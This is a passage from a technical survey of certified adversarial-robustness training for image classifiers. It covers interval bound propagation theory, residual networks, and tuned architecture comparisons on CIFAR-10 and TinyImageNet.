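The input box also contains points outside the subspace, and these affect the bounds. If every input has radius ε, the output radii are

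|U| |U|ᵀ 1 · ε under IBP and |UUᵀ| 1 · ε for the optimal box,

where 1 is a vector of ones. The theorem assumes that the subspace and its basis have random directions. The average IBP radius is then exactly

ck · ε, with c = 1/d + 2(d − 1)/(πd),

and c approaches 2/π, or about 0.64, as d grows. For fixed k and large d, the average optimal radius approaches

(2/√π) · Γ((k+1)/2)/Γ(k/2) · ε,

which is close to 0.8√k · ε when k is large.

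Both results follow from the size of U's entries, which is typically about 1/√d. In the compressing layer, each of the k neurons adds the absolute values of d such entries, so its radius is about √d times ε. The expanding layer multiplies this radius by another entry of about 1/√d, which cancels the √d, so each neuron contributes a fixed amount to every output radius and the total is proportional to k. Computing the optimal box adds the k contributions with their signs before taking absolute values, so most of them cancel and the total grows only like √k.

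For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. With k = 20, the IBP radius grows on average by a factor of 12.7 and the optimal radius by about 3.5. With k = 100, the factors are about 64 and 8, so an input radius of 2/255 would become about 127/255 under IBP, while the optimal radius would be about 16/255. The IBP interval would span nearly the whole range of pixel values.

Mao and colleagues checked the theorem by random sampling, with 10,000 samples for each input dimension. The constant c settled at about 0.64 once d reached 100. In a separate test on synthetic data, the IBP radius grew linearly with the width of the bottleneck, while the optimal radius grew more slowly.

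In the theorem, the box grows with k, the number of dimensions that the data occupy. The designer of a network can't choose k, so this growth isn't an argument against width. Width helps when the hidden layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, because the network can then copy each input to its own neuron and neither box grows.

Extra width makes the better solution possible, but training still has to find it. For example, two layers that each apply the earlier two-by-two matrix divided by √2 copy their input exactly, but IBP doubles the radius. Two layers with identity matrices compute the same function, and IBP is exact for them.

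This theory fits the fully connected network on MNIST well because all its layers are narrower than the input. It explains less about CNN7, whose convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 have between 32,768 and 65,536 neurons each, at least ten times the number of inputs. Only the fully connected hidden layer, with 512 neurons, is narrower than the input. By that layer, the network needs to preserve only what distinguishes the classes, whereas the theorem assumes that it must reconstruct the whole input.

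The theorem also doesn't cover widths between k and d, and it assumes random directions, while training can produce better ones. It therefore supports the view that an IBP network must not be too narrow, but doesn't predict the small gains from making CNN7 even wider.

### A convergence theorem for very wide networks

If poor fit is the problem, a sufficiently wide network might be expected to solve it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that this works for a two-layer ReLU network, but only at very small radii. The network has m hidden neurons and distinguishes two classes with the output

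f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ · x).

Each aᵣ is randomly set to 1 or −1 and stays fixed. Training changes only the first-layer weights wᵣ, which start as independent standard normal variables. It follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem also assumes that no two training inputs can become parallel within the allowed perturbations, because the network couldn't treat such inputs independently.

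Under these conditions, if ε is small enough and the network is wide enough, IBP training reaches zero certified error on the training set with high probability. IBP then proves every training image robust, so the looseness of its bounds no longer matters for those images.

The proof relies on the weights hardly moving. By time t, each neuron's weight vector has moved by at most nt/√m, where n is the number of training examples and m is the network's width. In a wide network, few neurons therefore switch between active and inactive. As long as this holds, the loss shrinks at least as fast as a constant times exp(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ measures how independently the network at initialization can improve its bounds on different training examples.

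The guarantee lasts until the weights have moved too far, and the time this takes grows in proportion to √m, where m is the width. In ordinary training, the initial loss doesn't grow with width, so a wide enough network always has enough time to fit the data.

In IBP training, the initial loss can also grow with width. The proof bounds it by a constant times

n√m · dε/δ + n/δ,

where d is the number of inputs and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term appears because IBP adds the absolute contributions of all m neurons, which the factor 1/√m only partly offsets. The time that training needs grows with this loss. Both the available time and the required time can therefore grow like √m, and extra width helps only if the available time grows faster. This requires ε to be below a constant times

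δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 · n⁴).

As ε approaches this limit, the required width grows without bound. (The printed theorem has n³ in the limit and a plus sign in the width requirement, but the proof leads to n⁴ and a minus sign.) A further limit on ε keeps the neurons' states stable.

Above the limit, the theorem gives no guarantee at any width, but it doesn't prove that training must fail. The limit is also extremely strict. For about 11,000 MNIST images, d^2.5 · n⁴ exceeds 10²³, so the guaranteed radii are far smaller than any used in practice. The useful part of the result is its explanation of how loose initial bounds can cancel the benefit of width during training.

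### Eighty thousand neurons at ε = 0.04

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of width by training two-layer fully connected networks to distinguish the MNIST digits 2 and 5, with ε fixed for all 70 epochs. At the same width, IBP training always had a higher training error than ordinary training. At ε = 0.04, the error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fitted in their graphics card's memory. At larger values of ε, networks with 2,000 and 5,000 neurons ended with errors near 50%, close to random guessing.

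This supports the view that optimization limits IBP training and that width alone can't remove the limit. Wang and colleagues suspect that λ₀ becomes very small at large radii, which would slow training at any width.

But IBP can work on MNIST at ε above 0.04. The fully connected network of Mao and colleagues had only 100 neurons per hidden layer, yet it reached a certified accuracy of 67.71% on all ten digits at ε = 0.1. It also trained for 70 epochs, but ε rose gradually over the first 20. The two experiments also differ in depth and initialization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this warm-up. It does show that a good training procedure can make IBP work at a larger ε than 80,000 neurons did.

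The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the small gains from width in CNN7, where training begins with a small ε and the initialization limits the size of the boxes. The theorem applies only to two-layer networks, so it can't explain why accuracy falls beyond seven layers.

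## Residual networks trained with interval losses

In plain networks trained with IBP, accuracy fell beyond seven layers, even though a deeper network could in principle copy a shallower one. Residual networks make this copying easy. Each block computes y = x + f(x), where f is a branch containing the block's weights and a skip connection carries the input x past it. If f outputs zero, the block passes x on unchanged. This design made very deep networks practical in ordinary training, but interval bounds treat x and f(x) as independent and so lose precision at every addition. Residual networks only slightly deeper than CNN7 have trained well with IBP but have not beaten CNN7. An 18-layer residual network failed to reach useful interval bounds with most IBP-based losses, though it was trained on a short schedule, which suits these losses badly.

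### Adding two boxes

For y = x + f(x), IBP adds the lower bounds of x and f(x), and separately their upper bounds, so the radius of y is the radius of x plus the radius of f(x).

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the branch computes f(x) = −x/2. The block's output is x + f(x) = x/2, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. IBP bounds the branch between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds this to [−1, 1], which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The output could reach 1.5 only if x were 1 on the skip connection and −1 in the branch. From an input radius of 1, the exact radius shrinks to 0.5 and the IBP radius grows to 1.5, so tightness is 1/3.

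The loss compounds from block to block. The table shows the result after eight blocks that each compute f(x) = wx, starting from a radius of 1.

| Branch weight w | Exact radius | IBP radius | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0039 | 25.6 | 0.00015 |
| −0.1 | 0.43 | 2.14 | 0.20 |
| −0.01 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| +0.5 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 1 |

If the residual branch is a single weight matrix W, the exact output radius is |I + W|r and the IBP radius is (I + |W|)r, where I is the identity matrix and r is the input radius. The two differ only where W has a negative diagonal entry, so a single addition loses precision only when a neuron has a negative weight on its own earlier value. Positive weights cause no error because the skip connection and the branch then move the output in the same direction. A block needs negative diagonal weights to weaken a feature that earlier blocks computed.

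If the branch is purely linear, a program could compute the exact radius by adding I and W before taking absolute values. This doesn't work when the branch contains an unstable ReLU, although affine arithmetic would still cancel the linear part.

Skip connections in DenseNets concatenate the outputs of earlier layers instead of adding them. Concatenation doesn't enlarge any interval, but the error appears in the next layer. If that layer adds x and −x/2 with weights of 1, IBP again computes a radius of 1.5 instead of 0.5.

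Skip connections also tighten the sign condition for exact bounds. In a plain linear network with d neurons per layer and no zero weights, each extra layer adds d signs that can be set freely during training. In a residual network, the skip path from a neuron to itself has weight +1, so exact bounds require every other path with the same start and end to be positive too. With two or more blocks whose branches are single matrices without zeros, every block must therefore have the same sign pattern, which has d − 1 free signs however many blocks there are. A branch with two weight matrices is less restricted because its hidden neurons can have their own signs, but it adds only d free signs, where two plain layers would add 2d.

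However, residual networks can avoid this restriction more easily than plain ones. A plain layer needs large weights to pass the signal on, but a residual branch can have weights near zero because the skip connection still carries the signal.

### Branches with small weights

If a residual branch multiplies the radius of its input by g, the block multiplies the IBP radius by 1 + g. After K blocks the factor is (1 + g)^K, which never exceeds e^(gK). With g = 1/K, the radius grows less than threefold at any depth. A plain network with the same small gain in each layer would shrink both the radius and the signal to almost nothing.

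IBP initialization sets the gain of each layer to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that a skip connection around such a layer doubles the average interval width, since the layer's input and output are equally wide. This factor of 2 doesn't depend on the number of inputs per neuron, but it can compound to 256 after eight additions. They suggest removing it by halving the weights that follow each skip connection. Like any rescaling, this shrinks the boxes without making them tighter.

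Tightness at random initialization can nevertheless be much better than in a plain network. In a wide linear network with K blocks, each with a one-layer branch whose random weights give a gain of 1, the IBP radius doubles at every block and reaches 2^K times the input radius. The exact radius is about 1 + √K times the input radius, because each output includes its own input with weight 1 plus small contributions from the branches, which have random signs, so their total grows like √K.

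For eight blocks, the factors are 256 and about 3.8, so tightness is about 0.015. A plain linear network with eight layers of 512 neurons starts with a tightness of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The residual network starts with tighter bounds because its branches barely change the signal, so its initial output is close to its input.

Batch normalization can undo this advantage. Inside a branch, it scales a weak signal back up to a standard size and enlarges the intervals by the same factor. The branch's correction is then no longer small, and the intervals can grow by much more than a factor of 2 per block. The measurements below on an 18-layer residual network show this kind of growth.

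### Early residual networks

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used IBP to train WideResNet-10-10 on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. WideResNets are residual networks with relatively few layers and many channels. This one has about eight times as many hidden neurons as CNN7 (1.8 million) but only about half as many parameters (8 million). They again raised ε gradually and ended training with equal weights on the ordinary and the IBP loss. The table shows the results for ε = 1/255 with all 1,000 classes.

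| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.16% | 0.00% | – |
| Adversarial | 48.48% | 29.97% | – |
| IBP | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

A classifier that always gives the same answer would be correct for 0.1% of the images, so the bounds on this network were far from useless. However, training on them reduced natural accuracy by about two thirds. Loose bounds explain little of the low certified accuracy, because the network withstood PGD attacks on only 9.12% of the images and even a perfect verifier could have added at most three percentage points. The comparison includes no network without skip connections, so it doesn't show whether they helped.

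Gowal and colleagues certified this network with IBP alone because a complete verifier was too slow. Programs can now compute more precise bounds than IBP's for networks of this size. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) computed DeepPoly bounds for ResNet50, a residual network with 2.94 million neurons. None of the other DeepPoly programs they tested could finish the computation. They improved speed but did not settle whether such bounds are tight enough to prove much about a deep network without certified training.

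In 2020, a more efficient version of CROWN-IBP made it practical to train a DenseNet, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt (a residual network whose branches run several narrow convolutions in parallel). It bounds the loss directly, as a single number, whereas the original bounds each logit difference separately and so needs more computation and memory as the number of classes grows. Without this change, the DenseNet and the Wide-ResNet didn't fit on four graphics cards for TinyImageNet, even with one image per card.

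The larger networks brought no breakthrough. The lowest verified error on CIFAR-10 before Shi and colleagues, 66.62%, came from a plain convolutional network. On TinyImageNet the lowest was 84.14%, after 800 epochs. Shi and colleagues later reached 82.49% in 80 epochs with a Wide-ResNet one fifth the size of the one used in 2020. Because they also changed the initialization, the penalties and the batch normalization, the improvement doesn't show that the smaller size helped, only that these changes to training mattered more than a fivefold difference in size.

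### Residual networks with the same remedies as CNN7

Shi and colleagues made the fairest early comparison, because they trained CNN7, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNeXt with the same initialization, warm-up penalties and schedules. All three networks had batch normalization after every layer and a fully connected hidden layer with 512 neurons.

The residual networks were not very deep. The Wide-ResNet had three blocks of two convolutions each, with 8 times the usual number of channels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 10 times on TinyImageNet. The ResNeXt had three blocks on the first two datasets and six on TinyImageNet. The comparison therefore tests the effect of skip connections and block design more than that of great depth.

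The table shows average verified errors, with the number of epochs of rising ε in brackets. Certification used IBP alone.

| Dataset and ε | Epochs | CNN7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 70 (20) | 11.03% | 11.76% | 13.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70 (20) | 68.81% | 68.71% | 70.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 160 (80) | 65.58% | 65.91% | 66.91% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 80 (10) | 82.45% | 82.49% | 85.77% |
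| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 80 (20) | 82.36% | 82.75% | 85.78% |

CNN7 and the Wide-ResNet are nearly tied on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but CNN7 has a clear lead on MNIST. On the longer CIFAR-10 schedule, they differ by 0.33 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs of CNN7 (0.32). On the shorter schedule, the Wide-ResNet leads by 0.10 points, which is also too little to matter.

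The residual networks were no better than CNN7 on ordinary images either. On the longer CIFAR-10 schedule, natural accuracy was 48.28% for CNN7, 48.05% for the Wide-ResNet and 46.32% for the ResNeXt.

On CIFAR-10, the residual networks did no better than CNN7, although they used more computation over the same 160 epochs. Shi and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 2.6 hours on one graphics card for CNN7, 5.5 hours for the Wide-ResNet and 5.2 hours for the ResNeXt.

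ResNeXt did worst in every row, but it differs from CNN7 in more than its skip connections. Each of its blocks compresses the data into a narrow layer before expanding it, and the earlier theory of bottlenecks suggests that this widens IBP boxes. The gap was largest on TinyImageNet, where ResNeXt had twice as many blocks as on CIFAR-10 and a bottleneck a quarter as wide. Its poor result there could come from the greater depth, the narrower bottleneck, or both.

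Shi and colleagues also removed the Wide-ResNet's average pooling layer, which replaces groups of values with their means, because it harmed results with every training method they tried. CNN7 has no such layer, so the residual network did best after a change that made it more like CNN7.

The evidence that exploding bounds held the residual networks back is mixed. Compared with plain IBP training, the initialization and penalties lowered ResNeXt's verified error by 1.93 points on MNIST and 1.32 points on the TinyImageNet schedule with 20 epochs of rising ε, but lowered CNN7's by only 1.00 and 0.48 points. On the longer CIFAR-10 schedule, the error fell by almost the same amount for all three networks (1.43 points for CNN7, 1.54 for the Wide-ResNet and 1.37 for the ResNeXt), so the initialization and penalties did not close the gap between them.

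All of these networks trained successfully, reaching verified errors close to the best at the time, but their skip connections did not improve the results.

### An 18-layer network with an initial loss of 10¹⁶

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* examines a much deeper residual network, which behaved differently. This network, PreActResNet18, has 18 layers in eight residual blocks and applies batch normalization and ReLU before each convolution in a block. The paper's main aim is to test whether IBP-based losses can prevent catastrophic overfitting, rather than to certify networks. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on one-step attacks, which take little compute, suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. The paper uses PreActResNet18 with short training schedules because researchers usually study this failure in that setting.

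The paper compares the IBP loss of three untrained networks on the CIFAR-10 training images at ε = 24/255. CNN-5 is a shallower version of CNN7, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Network | Layers | IBP loss before training |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-5 | 5 | 1.11 × 10⁴ |
| CNN7 | 7 | 8.67 × 10⁵ |
| PreActResNet18 | 18 | 2.20 × 10¹⁶ |

At the start of training, all three losses are far above 2.3, the loss from giving every class equal probability, so the bounds are useless. But the residual network's loss is about 25 billion times CNN7's.

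The loss grows by a surprisingly steady factor per layer. The two extra layers from CNN-5 to CNN7 multiply it by 78, and the eleven extra layers from CNN7 to PreActResNet18 multiply it by 2.5 × 10¹⁰. Both work out to about 8.8 per layer. The close match is partly luck, because the networks also differ in their channels and filter sizes, but it gives no sign that the skip connections slowed the growth. Eight additions that each doubled the radius would account for a factor of only 256, so most of the growth must come from the branches.

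### How the hybrid losses fared

The paper next tuned several hybrid losses to make PreActResNet18 as easy as possible to certify with IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The adversarial examples came from N-FGSM, a one-step attack that starts from a noisy version of the image. Training lasted 30 epochs.

Plain IBP training failed with numerical errors. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP reached negligible certified accuracy at best. MTL-IBP adds the adversarial and IBP losses, while CC-IBP averages the logit differences and their bounds before computing the loss. Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the adversarial and IBP losses, reached almost 20% certified accuracy.

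The paper also reports runs of MTL-IBP, SABR and CC-IBP in which both the weight of the interval bounds and their radius rose from zero over the first 25 epochs. This made training more stable and allowed larger weights, but introducing the bounds too abruptly was not the only cause of MTL-IBP's failure.

| Method | Final IBP loss without gradual increase | Final IBP loss with gradual increase |
|---|---|---|
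| MTL-IBP | 44.50 | 9.89 |
| CC-IBP | 56.47 | 24.06 |
| SABR | 185.51 | 69.09 |

All final losses remained well above 2.3. The gradual increase also slightly reduced resistance to PGD attacks. Weights larger than those chosen caused numerical problems or produced networks that assigned every image to the same class.

The bounds on PreActResNet18 were so extreme that SABR needed a much smaller λ, the factor that scales its box, than on CNN7. Values such as 0.1 or 0.4 work well on CNN7, but PreActResNet18 required 0.0001 with the gradual increase and one billionth without it.

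### Why multiplying the losses works better

MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP both combine an adversarial loss with an IBP loss, but a huge IBP loss affects them very differently. The table shows the combined loss as the IBP loss falls, assuming an adversarial loss of 2.

| IBP loss | MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | MTL-IBP, α = 10⁻¹⁵ | Exp-IBP, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 102 | 94 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 2.000001 | 15 |
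| 10 | 2.8 | 2.00000000000001 | 2.3 |

With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is enormous at the start and training becomes unstable. With α = 10⁻¹⁵, the loss starts at a manageable size, but the interval term has almost vanished by the time the IBP loss has fallen to one billion, so tightening the bounds further barely reduces the total loss. The Exp-IBP loss stays manageable throughout and still responds to the bounds when they are small.

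Taking logarithms shows why:

ln L_Exp = (1 − α) · ln L_adv + α · ln L_IBP.

Halving the IBP loss lowers the Exp-IBP loss by a fixed proportion, about 7% for α = 0.1, however large the IBP loss is. In MTL-IBP, halving the IBP loss lowers the total loss a lot when the IBP loss is large but very little when it is small.

The gradients differ in the same way. MTL-IBP adds α∇L_IBP to the update, and this term grows with the box. The gradient of Exp-IBP is

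L_Exp · [(1 − α) · ∇L_adv/L_adv + α · ∇L_IBP/L_IBP],

where dividing by L_IBP removes most of the effect of the box's size. This matters more in deeper networks. The width of an IBP box is roughly a product with one factor per layer, so its logarithm is roughly a sum with one term per layer. Extra layers then add to the logarithm instead of multiplying the loss.

The paper illustrates the difference with small artificial networks that have two neurons per layer. Their first layer has weights of size w, and each later layer doubles its input. For the input box used in the paper, the IBP bound on the correct logit minus the wrong one is

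−10w · 2^(n−1) − 2,

where n is the number of layers. With w = 1, the IBP loss is about 642 for seven layers and about 1.3 million for eighteen. The adversarial loss stays fixed at about 2.1.

These IBP bounds are exact, because some allowed input produces the stated logit difference. The example therefore shows that adding the two losses is difficult when one of them is enormous, even if the bounds are exact.

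On the deeper artificial network, the MTL-IBP loss either was unaffected by the interval bounds or exploded with them. On the shallow one, a suitable α made it behave much like Exp-IBP. The paper uses this similarity to explain why the two methods perform about equally well on CNN7, where shallow depth, special initialization and a gradual increase in ε keep the bounds from growing that large.

Exp-IBP training on PreActResNet18 cut the average IBP loss on the training images from above 10¹⁷ in the first epoch to 2.67 in the second. Yet the network's final certified accuracy was below 20%, while CNN7 reached about 34% with plain IBP on Shi and colleagues' longer schedule. The schedules differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result shows that reducing a huge loss isn't enough to produce high certified accuracy.

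### What tight bounds cost

Exp-IBP's certified accuracy came with a large drop in empirical robustness. Tuning the losses for tight bounds made PreActResNet18 considerably less resistant to PGD at 8/255 than training on N-FGSM alone.

Training for certifiable bounds can greatly reduce accuracy even in a network that is not very deep, such as CNN7. At the same radius, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* trained CNN7 for 160 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Exp-IBP with α = 0.005 reached 76.30% natural accuracy and withstood attacks on 38.44% of the images, but IBP could certify none of the images. Plain IBP reached 39.37% natural accuracy and withstood attacks on 29.43%, with 29.02% certified. Training for certifiable bounds thus lowered empirical robustness by about 9 points and natural accuracy by about 37 points.

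The conflict between certification and empirical robustness depends on the radius and can disappear at larger radii. In the paper's experiments training PreActResNet18 with FGSM, a one-step attack without noise, Exp-IBP prevented catastrophic overfitting only if it made the IBP loss very small. At 8/255, the resulting networks were less robust to attacks than those trained with MTL-IBP, but at 24/255 they were more robust.

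The paper also compares the three architectures at 24/255 with settings tuned for resistance to AutoAttack. All networks in this table trained for 30 epochs. PGD-10 is adversarial training with ten attack steps per image and no interval bounds.

| Network | Exp-IBP | PGD-10 | Chosen α for Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-5 | 15.26% | 15.28% | 0.4 |
| CNN7 | 14.50% | 16.03% | 0.2 |
| PreActResNet18 | 13.67% | 15.83% | 0.02 |

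Exp-IBP did worse as the network got deeper. PGD-10 didn't follow this pattern and was weakest on CNN-5. The differences are small, and Exp-IBP's standard deviation on PreActResNet18 was 1.30 points, so the ranking alone is modest evidence that depth harms interval-based training in particular.

Consistent with this, tuning gave the interval bounds 20 times less weight in PreActResNet18 than in CNN-5. The difference is much larger for ForwAbs, a simpler method in the paper. It multiplies the absolute values of all weight matrices, as IBP would if every ReLU passed its input through unchanged, and adds the resulting output width to the adversarial loss as a penalty. The best coefficient for this penalty was about 10⁻⁸ on CNN-5, 10⁻¹⁰ on CNN7 and 10⁻²⁴ on PreActResNet18. The tiny coefficient on the residual network mainly offsets the very large boxes there.

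MTL-IBP was fragile even when used only to resist attacks. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, N-FGSM alone didn't suffer catastrophic overfitting on PreActResNet18, but adding the IBP loss with a weight of 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ caused it at a perturbation radius of 12/255. The paper dropped MTL-IBP from its remaining experiments.

On CIFAR-100, the IBP-based losses again gave better trade-offs on the plain networks than on PreActResNet18, but multi-step adversarial training beat them on all three networks. The paper speculates that PreActResNet18 may lack the capacity to keep its bounds tight and stay robust to attacks on this dataset. If so, an 18-layer network can be too small for the task even though its depth already makes the bounds hard to control.

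### How much the short schedule matters

PreActResNet18's difficulties can't be blamed on depth alone, because the training procedure lacked most of the features that make IBP work on CNN7.

| Feature | PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | CNN7 on the longer schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 30 | 160 |
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
| Peak learning rate | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| Initial epoch without perturbations | No | Yes |
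| Radius of the attack | Full from the start | Rises over 80 epochs |
| Gradient clipping | No | Yes |

Gradient clipping limits the overall norm of each gradient without changing its direction. If the IBP loss is around 10¹⁷, clipping prevents steps so large that they could destroy the network. The paper lists the lack of clipping as a major reason plain IBP is unstable, along with the network's depth and the lack of a gradual increase in ε.

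MTL-IBP increased the radius of its interval bounds gradually over 25 of the 30 epochs, leaving only five at the full radius. CNN7 trains at the full radius for 79 epochs on the longer schedule. Even a slow increase is harder to use on the deeper PreActResNet18. Before training, the IBP loss, when large, is roughly proportional to ε. At one millionth of the 24/255 radius, CNN7's loss would already be close to an ordinary value, while PreActResNet18's would still be around 10¹⁰. Training therefore has to tighten the residual network's bounds while ε is still extremely small.

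A network can train successfully despite a large initial loss. CNN7's IBP loss at 24/255 is close to a million before training, yet plain IBP on the longer schedule gave it a certified accuracy of 16.56% at that radius. The IBP-trained network also withstood AutoAttack on 16.73% of the images, compared with 15.14% for the network trained with PGD-10, but its natural accuracy was much lower, at 23.51% compared with 39.99%.

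The longer schedule can also work for residual networks, as it did for Shi and colleagues' Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* cites a third example, a residual network that De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained with IBP for 160 epochs. That network withstood AutoAttack on 32.5% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

The paper ran the 160-epoch schedule on CNN7 but not on PreActResNet18, so its results don't show whether slower training with gradient clipping would stabilize the deeper network. Stable training wouldn't guarantee a gain over CNN7 either, since the Wide-ResNet had the full set of remedies and twice the training time on CIFAR-10 and only matched CNN7.

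## Architecture comparisons after careful tuning

The earlier comparisons used shared training settings, which may have favoured CNN7. Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned five versions of the network separately. A double-width CNN7 did well throughout, but the standard CNN7 and a few five-layer networks were also among the best. In most cases, the standard CNN7 improved more from retuning than it had from doubling its width in earlier work.

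### Pareto fronts

A single pair of natural and certified accuracies is a poor basis for ranking networks, because most training methods can trade the first for the second. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the networks that no other network in the comparison dominates.

The table shows five networks trained with SABR on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

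| Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CNN7, original settings | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| Double-width CNN7 | 79.89% | 63.28% |
| Standard CNN7, retuned (A) | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| Standard CNN7, retuned (B) | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| Standard CNN7, retuned (C) | 79.90% | 64.49% |

The double-width network, from Mao and colleagues, dominates the original standard one, and network B dominates both. A, B and C form the Pareto front, since each step from A to C lowers natural accuracy and raises certified accuracy. Comparing the double-width network only with A would suggest that width adds 3 points of certified accuracy, although B is better than the double-width network on both measures.

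### The automated search

Kaulen and colleagues searched for good settings for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches with different random seeds. Each search trained 100 networks, each with one combination of settings. The first ten combinations were random. After that, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried combinations, and the search picked the one expected to extend the front the most.

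The settings included the optimizer, learning rate, warm-up length, penalty strength and training radius, which could be up to twice the test radius. SABR and MTL-IBP also had adjustable attacks and their own trade-off parameters.

Completely verifying every trial would have taken too long, so the searches estimated certified accuracy with faster, incomplete verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues then ran αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, on the networks in the resulting fronts, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image in the main experiments. Where a front contained many nearly identical networks, they verified one from each group of similar networks.

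This shortcut can miss good networks. On the fronts, the rankings from incomplete and complete verification had an average correlation of 0.76, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In *CTBENCH*, the choice of verifier reversed the ranking of the IBP and MTL-IBP networks at the same radius. Their certified accuracies were 54.57% and 23.31% with CROWN-IBP bounds, but 55.99% and 64.41% with branch and bound. If larger networks depend more on branch and bound, the search may discard their best settings before complete verification begins.

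### Five versions of CNN7

Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with narrower, wider, shallower and deeper networks. The table gives the computing time for SABR.

| Network | Change from CNN7 | Search time | Average verification time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | Two layers fewer | 111 hours | 10.6 seconds |
| Narrow CNN7 | Half the channels | 173 hours | 14.0 seconds |
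| CNN7 | – | 227 hours | 52.0 seconds* |
| CNN9 | Two layers more | 336 hours | 18.9 seconds |
| Wide CNN7 | Twice the channels | 400 hours | 21.4 seconds |

\* With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The limit for the other networks was 300 seconds.

For each training method, they combined the results of all five architectures into one front. Wide CNN7 gave very strong trade-offs across the whole range, but other networks also reached the combined fronts:

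- For SABR, more than half the front consisted of standard CNN7 networks, particularly where certified accuracy was high.
- For MTL-IBP, the front included three standard CNN7 networks and one CNN5.
- For CROWN-IBP, it included one CNN5.
- For plain IBP, it included one standard CNN7, with a trade-off similar to those of the wide networks.

Kaulen and colleagues do not mention a CNN9 or a narrow CNN7 on any of these fronts, so there is no sign that separate tuning made the CNN9's two extra layers useful. This agrees with the earlier depth results. Wider networks still had an advantage, but it was less consistent than in the original comparison.

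CNN5 differs from CNN7 in more than depth. It halves the image resolution twice, while CNN7 halves it once, so the presence of CNN5 doesn't show that five layers are generally as good as seven.

The standard network accounted for most of the SABR front but only one point on the IBP front. This is surprising because, if extra width is most useful when IBP constrains the weights only weakly, wide networks should do better with SABR than with plain IBP. Differences in verification may explain the result.

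### How a time limit can favour smaller networks

Kaulen and colleagues call the architecture comparison preliminary and warn that the 300-second limit may favour smaller models. Each verification step takes longer on the larger networks. These networks also need more memory, so the verifier processed only 512 subproblems at a time for wide CNN7 and CNN9, compared with 1,024 for the others. With a wide network, the verifier may therefore run out of time on an image it could have proved robust under a longer limit.

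The average times limit how large this effect can be. On the wide SABR networks, the average is 21.4 seconds and the time limit is 300, so at most about 7% of the images can have used the full time. The maximum is about 3.5% for CNN5 with SABR and 1.6% for wide CNN7 with plain IBP. The true shares are probably lower, and some undecided images would turn out not to be robust. Still, the leading networks are often less than a point apart, so even a fraction of 7 points could change their ranking. With plain IBP, the possible change is much smaller.

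The standard CNN7 may also have had a longer verification time limit than the other four networks. Kaulen and colleagues list its verification times only for the 1,000-second limit and don't say which limit applied to its results in the architecture comparison. If it was the longer 1,000-second limit, that could help explain the network's large share of the SABR front.

The earlier finding that 100 seconds per image is enough on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that a short limit is fair to networks of different sizes, because it comes from comparing different settings for the standard CNN7, where each verification step takes about the same time. Even for CNN7, TinyImageNet needed about 250 seconds.

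### Retuning compared with doubling the width

The next table compares two ways of improving CNN7, with all changes in percentage points. The retuning columns compare networks from Kaulen and colleagues with those in the original publications. The width columns compare double-width and standard networks from Mao and colleagues.

| Dataset and ε | Method | Retuning, natural | Retuning, certified | Double width, natural | Double width, certified |
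|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | +4.56 | +2.69 | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | +2.72 | +1.27 | +0.65 | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | +3.65 | +0.12 | +0.48 | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | +2.55 | −0.17 | +0.78 | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | +8.32 | +2.92 | +0.07 | +0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | +11.76 | +8.40 | +0.34 | +0.15 |

Retuning improved natural accuracy more than doubling the width did in all six rows, and certified accuracy more in five. The largest difference is for SABR on TinyImageNet, where retuning raised certified accuracy from 20.46% to 28.86%. The exception for certified accuracy is SABR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the width comparison there started from a weaker baseline. The double-width network reached 34.95% certified and 51.56% natural accuracy, and the retuned standard network reached 34.96% and 54.93%.

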